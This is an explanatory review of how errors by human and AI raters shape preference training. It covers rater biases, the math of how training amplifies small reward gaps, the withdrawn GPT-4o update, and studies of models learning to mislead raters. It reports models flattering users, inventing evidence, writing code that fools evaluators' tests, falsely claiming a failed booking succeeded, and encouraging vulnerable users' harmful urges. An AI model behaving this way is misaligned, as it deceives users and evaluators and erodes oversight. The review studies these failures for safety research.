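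They tested the method with judges they had deliberately biased, for example towards longer summaries. By default, 20% of the labels were clean. In all three tasks, the corrected version of DPO beat ordinary DPO trained on the same mixture of labels. For summaries, its win rate was 74.6%, compared with 71.8% for ordinary DPO and 81.6% for training only on clean labels. Across the tasks, the correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between ordinary DPO and training only on clean labels.

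However, the clean labels came from other AI models standing in for people. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels, but human raters are less consistent. The judges also disagreed with the clean labels on 33–37% of pairs, and the main comparisons do not include training on the clean 20% alone, so it is unclear how much the biased labels added.

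The results help explain why pooling human and AI labels can fail to improve on human labels alone, as Lee and colleagues had found when they combined the two kinds of feedback. Adding human labels to a much larger set of biased ones reduces the bias but does not remove it.

### Rewards that need no judge

For some tasks, a developer can do without both people and AI judges. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check:

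reward = 1 if the response passes, 0 if it fails

Liu, Zeng and colleagues list the usual automatic checks. A program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, runs unit tests on code, or applies a rule to some other output it can inspect. The policy then trains on the result of the check instead of a reward model's score.

Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs, in which the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer generates one poem with the instruction about the letter g and one without it, then labels the first as better without anyone having to read either poem.

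With an automatic check, there is no human rater for a response to mislead. If the right answer is 42, a confident, well-formatted argument for 41 earns nothing, and an invented citation does not help. Human fatigue, carelessness and preference for long answers also no longer affect the rating.

The remaining human errors lie in the answer key or the test. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that stores those three lists in sorted order will pass. Checking the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. Experts who examined exam answers for Yasunaga and colleagues often found flawed reasoning behind a correct choice.

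The larger limitation is that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out. A program can check that every sentence of the goldfish poem starts with g, or count the words in a letter of condolence, but these checks don't measure whether the poem is good or the letter's tone is cold.

Safety is difficult to check automatically for a similar reason. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would pass a filter for dangerous content, but Bai and colleagues describe such an assistant as harmless but completely useless. Deciding whether to answer a chemistry question requires weighing how the answer is likely to be used. Advice on whether to leave a job has no correct answer to check against, and its consequences may take years to appear. Developers still need a person or an AI judge to rate responses to such questions, and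 AI judges have their own biases, including one toward longer answers.

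## Do rater errors cancel out, or does training amplify them?

Averaging does not remove an error that most raters share. Whether rater errors can be treated as noise therefore depends on how often raters share errors and on what training does to a small shared error in the reward.

### Confident answers and long answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early test of shared errors, examined whether a confident tone makes people miss mistakes. The researchers had five language models answer how-to questions, write product descriptions and summarise news articles, using style instructions that raters could not see. One of these told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked which responses contained factual errors, and could use Wikipedia or Google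 to check. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, and crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. If the researchers' subset is typical, crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the faulty assertive responses, compared with up to 57% of the faulty cautious ones. The subset had only about 60 responses per style, and the researchers admit that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers' errors clearly favored assertive responses.

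Assertiveness also correlated positively with overall quality scores (0.68). This does not show that tone caused the scores, since good answers may simply sound more confident. But an earlier experiment in the same project suggests that raters do not cleanly separate different aspects of a response. When Hosking and colleagues showed people a response that belonged to a different prompt, they rightly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though a true statement remains true when it answers the wrong question. Asking raters to score accuracy separately from overall quality may therefore not make their accuracy judgments independent.

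Length had a similar effect. Raters in this project gave longer responses higher scores until repetition became a problem. A longer response may deserve a higher score if it contains more useful information, so it is unclear from this finding how much of the preference was an error.

### Agreement with the user

Another lean favours responses that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model:

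P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of weight × feature)

Each feature is 1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features. Raters also favoured truthfulness, so the two preferences conflicted on many pairs.

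In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. They paired a reply correcting the user with a persuasive reply agreeing with the user, and asked five crowdworkers to choose between each pair without looking anything up. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were judging someone else's belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

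Newer measurements are more favorable to the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta study that examines whether the agreement raters reward is inappropriate, since a model should agree with a user who is right. An AI grader judged how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. The study covered three datasets: the same Anthropic data, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries compared responses.

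| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. The preference is troubling when the user was wrong, and the datasets differ in those cases. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

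Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do, so it is too broad to say that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. They also point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly reward agreement, but a reward model may then learn to reward agreement without learning to check whether the user is right.

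### What newer reward models have learned

Shared biases affect training only if the reward model learns them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models. Four were at or near the top of a current leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To isolate the effect of length, they used school maths problems, where extra words do not improve a correct answer. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a padded correct one of about 480. The older model picked the shorter correct answer over the wrong one no more often than chance, but did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training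 data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. The crowdworkers in the 2023 study had made a similar mistake by trusting the assertive responses most.

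To test for agreement with users, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The older model switched most often, but one of the newer models still did so 58% of the time.

These results do not show that human raters caused the faults. Three of the five models came from the Skywork project, which relied mostly on AI labels, and a reward model can also inherit faults from the language model it is built on. But the faults have persisted despite several years of work to remove them.

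Some are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations on padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and so obtained a direction p that represents length. They then removed that direction from each new activation h before the model computed a score:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

When they used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty on doubt. It failed for agreement because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage.

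### Could the work itself shift raters' judgments?

Raters may also develop the same bias because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained distressing work changes what raters reward. A rater who has spent weeks labelling violent material might, for example, start to prefer immediate emotional reassurance to measured advice. The effect could carry over from safety labelling to preference comparisons, or come from upsetting conversations in the comparisons themselves.

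Suppose that rested raters choose the measured response 55% of the time and distressed raters choose it 30% of the time. If a quarter of the labels come from distressed raters, the measured response gets

0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 49%

of the labels and narrowly loses. More labels would not change this result if the proportion of distressed raters stayed the same, even if each person's state were independent of everyone else's. If raters' states also rise and fall together, the average becomes less precise. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two raters' errors, 100 raters provide only as much precision as about nine independent ones.

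The proposal is still untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer predictions and an audit plan, but no measurements of raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking. A proper test would require records of what each rater had seen beforehand, which developers rarely publish.

### When training makes a trait more common

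Most of the measured biases are modest, but Shapira and colleagues show how training can turn even a 55% to 45% preference into a large change in behaviour. Their proof starts from the exact solution to the training objective, which multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(βr) and divides by Z. Here r is the response's reward, β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

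Let g be 1 if a response has some trait, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Write E₀ for an average over the starting model's responses and E for an average over the trained policy's responses. The share of responses with the trait after training is

E[g] = E₀[g × exp(βr)] / Z

The divisor Z is itself an average, E₀[exp(βr)]. Subtracting the starting share from both sides gives

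E[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g × exp(βr)] − E₀[g] × E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z

The expression in the large brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

change in the trait's share = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

This is Theorem 1. Since Z is always positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward under the starting model. The same formula applies to good and bad traits, including length, an assertive tone and truthfulness, regardless of why the reward favours them.

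For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the result takes a simpler form. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) among the starting model's responses with the trait, and m₀ the average among those without it. Then

odds of the trait after training = odds before training × m₁ / m₀

### From 55% to 76%

Suppose raters who compare an agreeing response with a correction choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If 30% of the starting model's responses to users with false beliefs are sycophantic, the starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. When every sycophantic response scores 0.20 above every correction, m₁/m₀ equals exp(0.20 × β), which gives these results:

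| Optimization pressure | Multiplier on the odds | Sycophantic responses |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (no training) | 1.00 | 30% |
| β = 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| β = 5 | 2.73 | 54% |
| β = 10 | 7.44 | 76% |

At β = 10, most responses are sycophantic, even though raters only slightly preferred sycophantic responses. The figures stay the same if scores vary within each group, as long as they vary in the same way in both groups.

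Training also amplifies small preferences for good traits. If raters preferred the correction by 55% to 45%, the sycophantic share would fall from 30% to about 5% at β = 10. This helps to explain why preference training works even though raters often disagree, as long as they prefer the better response on average, even slightly.

The starting model also matters, because training has little to amplify if that model almost never goes along with a false belief. In the formula, the change in a trait's share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. If only 1% of the starting responses were sycophantic, the same gap would raise that to 7% at β = 10.

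### Weak pressure and strong pressure

Averages of exponentials are hard to estimate from labels, but the condition becomes simpler when β is small. In that case, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so

change in the trait's share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Under weak pressure, sycophancy therefore increases if sycophantic responses have a higher average reward than corrections. At β = 1 in the example, the approximation gives an increase of 1 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 4.4.

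Average rewards can mislead when pressure is strong, because the exponential gives a few very high scores great weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the effect reverses. Suppose every sycophantic response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are superb and score 5. Corrections then average only 0.05. Starting from 30%, the sycophantic share rises to 39% under weak pressure (β = 0.5) but falls to 1.4% under strong pressure (β = 2), because the policy has moved towards the superb corrections. If the rare high scores belonged to sycophantic responses instead, strong pressure could make a model more sycophantic even though weak pressure had made it less so. A developer who checks only average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, could miss this.

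Best-of-N works by rank. Let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. That response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). There are N chances to draw it, so selection multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1), and

change in the trait's share = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

The size of the reward gap then matters only through its effect on the ranking. If every sycophantic response in the example scores just above every correction, a correction wins only when all N draws are corrections, so the sycophantic share is 1 − 0.70^N, or 76% for N = 4. If scores within each group instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the two groups overlap heavily, and the share is only about 34% for N = 4 and 38% for N = 16. The risk from a small bias therefore depends largely on how much a response's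 other qualities affect its score.

### How biased labels create the reward gap

The theorem takes the reward as given. To connect it to raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, cannot tell the reward model which group is better. For each prompt, they define the raters' bias as

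B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing response. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough labels, the gap in average reward between the two groups equals B. In the example, P is 0.55 for every mixed pair, so B is 0.20.

The formula averages log-odds rather than win rates, so knowing how often raters choose the agreeing response is not enough to predict what training will do. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of all mixed comparisons, yet B is −0.09, and weak training pressure would reduce sycophancy.

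Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A further theorem guarantees that the reward still favours agreement if

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With probabilities between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.20 satisfies this condition only if the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. The guarantee is thus weak for small biases, though a reward model that fails the condition may still favour agreement.

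Rater bias may not cancel out even when prompts come from people on both sides of an issue. If half the users believe a certain diet is healthy, half believe it is dangerous, and raters slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, the labels will favour agreement without favouring either view of the diet. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to reward agreement without learning anything about nutrition.

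Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because it feels kinder or more supportive, even if they do not share the belief. They may also hold the same misconception and pick the response that seems true to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have a stronger effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, and that developers could reduce the bias by having someone else do the labelling. The large gap for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, is consistent with this conjecture, but the datasets in the Meta study differ in too many other ways to test it.

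### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions where the user either added a hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or objected to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

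The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. Correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, which is evidence against the idea that raters always reward flattery, but 30–40% is still a large minority. The estimate is also imprecise, because the two instructions may have produced differences in tone and length as well as in agreement. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour, which a user can hardly be wrong about.

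They then split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

Sharma and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern in 2023. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against the same reward model increased some kinds. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because the covariance depends on the starting model and the prompts as well as on the reward. Even where optimization helped, much of the sycophancy remained. In one test, they drew 4,096 responses per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the response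 that the reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced this to about 25%.

The Meta study tracked a bias through training, though the bias came from an AI judge's instructions rather than from people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one small Llama model with a judge that rewarded it and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 10 steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than those rewarded for the opposites. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, by which time it was positive for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The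 bias grew with training, but far less than in the example above.

### A penalty on agreement

If training amplifies a gap in the reward, a developer can try to remove the gap before training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents sycophancy from increasing. When a user holds a false belief, the corrected reward is

corrected r = r − λ × A

where A is 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty that exactly prevents amplification is

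λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example, λ is 0.20 at every value of β, and the sycophantic share stays at 30%. Of all policies that meet this condition, the corrected one is closest in KL to the policy that ordinary training would have produced, so it preserves as much as possible of what the raters taught. It does not reduce sycophancy below its starting level. A separate penalty for each prompt would also be expensive to calculate, so the researchers suggest a single average value for all prompts with false beliefs.

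Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Building the agreement detector is harder, because it must recognise agreement that a response only implies, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. The developer must also know when the user is wrong, or the penalty would discourage agreement with correct users too, a side effect Fein and colleagues encountered.

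### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of training on approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

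The update used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI found that the update's changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores flattering responses 0.20 below honest ones, user ratings score them 0.60 above, and the total reward gives user ratings a weight of w. The overall gap is then

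(1 − w) × (−0.20) + w × 0.60 = 0.80w − 0.20

The gap changes sign when w passes 0.25. If 30% of the starting responses are flattering and β is 10, a weight of 0.10 reduces that share to 11%, while a weight of 0.40 raises it to 59%. A moderate change in the weight can make training increase flattery instead of reducing it, even if neither signal changes. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or gaps.

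OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's memory feature made the problem worse, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. The Meta study makes this plausible. It tested 14 models with and without a short user profile before the question, and the profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. That effect occurs when the model is in use and does not depend on raters, so user ratings were probably not the only cause of the incident.

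OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users responded well in A/B tests, which give the new version to some users and the old one to others. It had no specific test for sycophancy. The A/B tests relied on the approval of the same kind of people whose approval had shaped the model, a weakness that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had warned about in 2019. A larger A/B test would have shown even more clearly that people liked the model.

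OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust how ChatGPT behaves. The Decoder reports that after the fuller review, OpenAI also decided to overhaul its testing and to let behavioural problems block a launch. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help where people come to regret advice that pleased them at first, but it will do less for those who never find out that the model was wrong.

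## Can a model learn to mislead its raters?

The earliest known case involves a simulated robot hand. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. In one task, the robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object. Raters could not judge depth in the video, so they rewarded what looked like a successful grasp. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to see.

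Saying that a model misleads its raters can mean three different things:

- Raters accept wrong outputs as correct.
- Training on raters' judgments makes them accept wrong outputs more often.
- The model produces an output in order to make raters believe something false.

People accepted the robot's failure as a success, and training must have made such mistakes more common, because the agent started with random movements. But there is no reason to think the robot intended anything, since any process that repeats whatever earns approval could find the same position without representing the people watching.

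### An experiment with 45 evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same thing happens with language models. They distinguish three rewards:

- The true reward is whether an output is actually correct.
- The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct.
- The training reward is an automatic score that stands in for human judgment during training.

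Training raises a model's reward, and developers hope that correctness will rise with it. If the reward has the same weaknesses as human raters, their approval could rise without any gain in correctness.

Both tasks in the experiment had known answers. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

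For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments for this kind of question and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they studied how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

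For each task, the researchers then had people evaluate outputs on 250 questions from before and after training, without telling them which model had written what. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and had already dropped recruits who did badly or cheated in a training round.

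| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

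The evaluators were as careful with the trained model's output as they had been before its training. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Yet between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the trained model's output. The programming result is the least certain, because it is based on ten people and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

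As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward and had people evaluate them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the earlier rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general. In the reading task, however, the true reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. Evaluators found them unconvincing and often marked "not sure", which counted as not accepting the answer. The lower false positive rate may therefore be due to weak arguments as well as less misleading ones.

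### What made the wrong outputs convincing

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, each argument defended the same answer throughout, and the invented quotations and statistics looked relevant. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked them.

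In the programming task, the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, faulty programs could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program convinced the evaluator. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with more complex logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on testing. It contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that they usually looked for first.

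Developers often check a model by reading a few of its outputs, but Wen and colleagues point out that the tactics that mislead raters can also fool developers. They call for more research on helping evaluators, for example with AI critics.

### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The policy received only the start of each passage, cut off at 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough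 information to answer the question.

The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues put its accuracy in the original Chatbot Arena setup at about 52% before training and 50% after, and random guessing between two answers would give 50%. In their reruns, trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that can only guess can earn more reward only by arguing better for its guess.

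Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance. They don't count this as reward hacking, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. But a model could still mislead people if its arguments score better while its answers remain guesses.

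According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team says it limited the information by design, since real raters cannot check everything either. This is partly fair, because reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, and the evaluators had three. But the evaluators could look up a quotation in the passage, while the reward model was not given the passage at all. The raters' lack of time also doesn't justify withholding the passage from the policy, which has to answer the question.

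This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the researchers chose the main flaw in that reward to imitate real evaluators. A developer who rewards programs for passing a few tests takes the same risk. However, training cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

People did accept more wrong outputs after training, and the critique does not overturn that finding. It does undermine the claim that this happened under standard practice, at least in the reading task. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's remaining mistakes, about 28% of its answers, more convincing than its earlier ones. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened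 in products trained on user feedback. They question how strongly that incentive operates when developers train on the judgments of paid raters.

### What newer models show

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern in newer models, though with an AI judge instead of people. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

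The model's mistakes had become more convincing. On a smaller sample, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterward. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before, so the judge was not simply favoring longer answers. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

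Accuracy was so low because Zhou had deliberately prevented the model from writing out its reasoning. This matters because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so

pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

At 21% accuracy, the gap can be at most 79 points, and Zhou observed 73.5. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84%, so the gap could be at most 16 points. The observed gap was 8.6 points.

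This helps reconcile the two reading experiments. A policy gains more from sounding right when it can only guess than when it can earn the reward by finding the correct answer. The risk of misleading raters should therefore be greatest on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, which are often also the hardest for raters to check.

A response can mislead without giving a wrong answer, so a check that counts only factual errors would miss some misleading responses. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (creating a false impression with true statements).

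### Treating gullible users differently

A model usually has little information about a paid rater, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and simulated the users with other language models.

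In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket. The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and users tend to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentions the error. With training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In another scenario, users tell the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, and some give it good ratings when it encourages them to give in. Even when these gullible users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving suitable advice to everyone else.

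Just 2% of users can have this effect because the exact solution to the usual training objective reweights the responses to each prompt separately. Suppose encouragement earns a reward of 1 from gullible users and −1 from the rest. A model that encouraged everyone would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage this. But if the prompt shows what kind of user is writing, the ratings of the other 98% have no effect on the response to that prompt, however few gullible users there are. Williams and colleagues used a different algorithm, and in practice a model also needs enough examples to learn the difference. Still, they saw little sign that the effect weakened when the share of gullible users was even smaller.

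The experiment made gullible users easy to recognise, because their background descriptions implied that they were easily convinced or depended too much on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not say the users were gullible. The larger limitation is that all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback is unrealistic, particularly in a scenario where users who take harmful advice always have a good experience. They argue the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful responses. They also found that harmful behaviour increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

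Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. Training often did not change the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gullible, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data to the training mix improved some scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix.

Williams and colleagues also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every scenario. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. Users would eventually have discovered the lie, but a gentle suggestion to reconsider the trip is harder to recognise as manipulation.

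Paid raters are harder to target in this way. A model that has no information about who will judge its response can learn only what works on raters in general. Raters who hold the conversation themselves are an exception, because their messages may reveal who they are.

Part of the problem is that users rate a response before they know its consequences. Someone who relied on a chatbot to book a flight would not rate it well after arriving at the airport without a ticket. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the later consequences and collecting feedback in hindsight. In its human study, a model trained this way helped people more than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and people rated it higher afterwards. The approach depends on the simulation including the consequence that matters.

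### When honest raters reward a slant

Training can also promote something raters do not want even when they judge every response correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) consider a model whose better answers also carry a slant, such as praise for a particular brand. Raters choose these answers because they are better, but a preference label does not record why they chose them, so the reward model may learn to reward the slant as well as the quality. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering because the model in training writes the responses that raters compare and so influences its own preference data.

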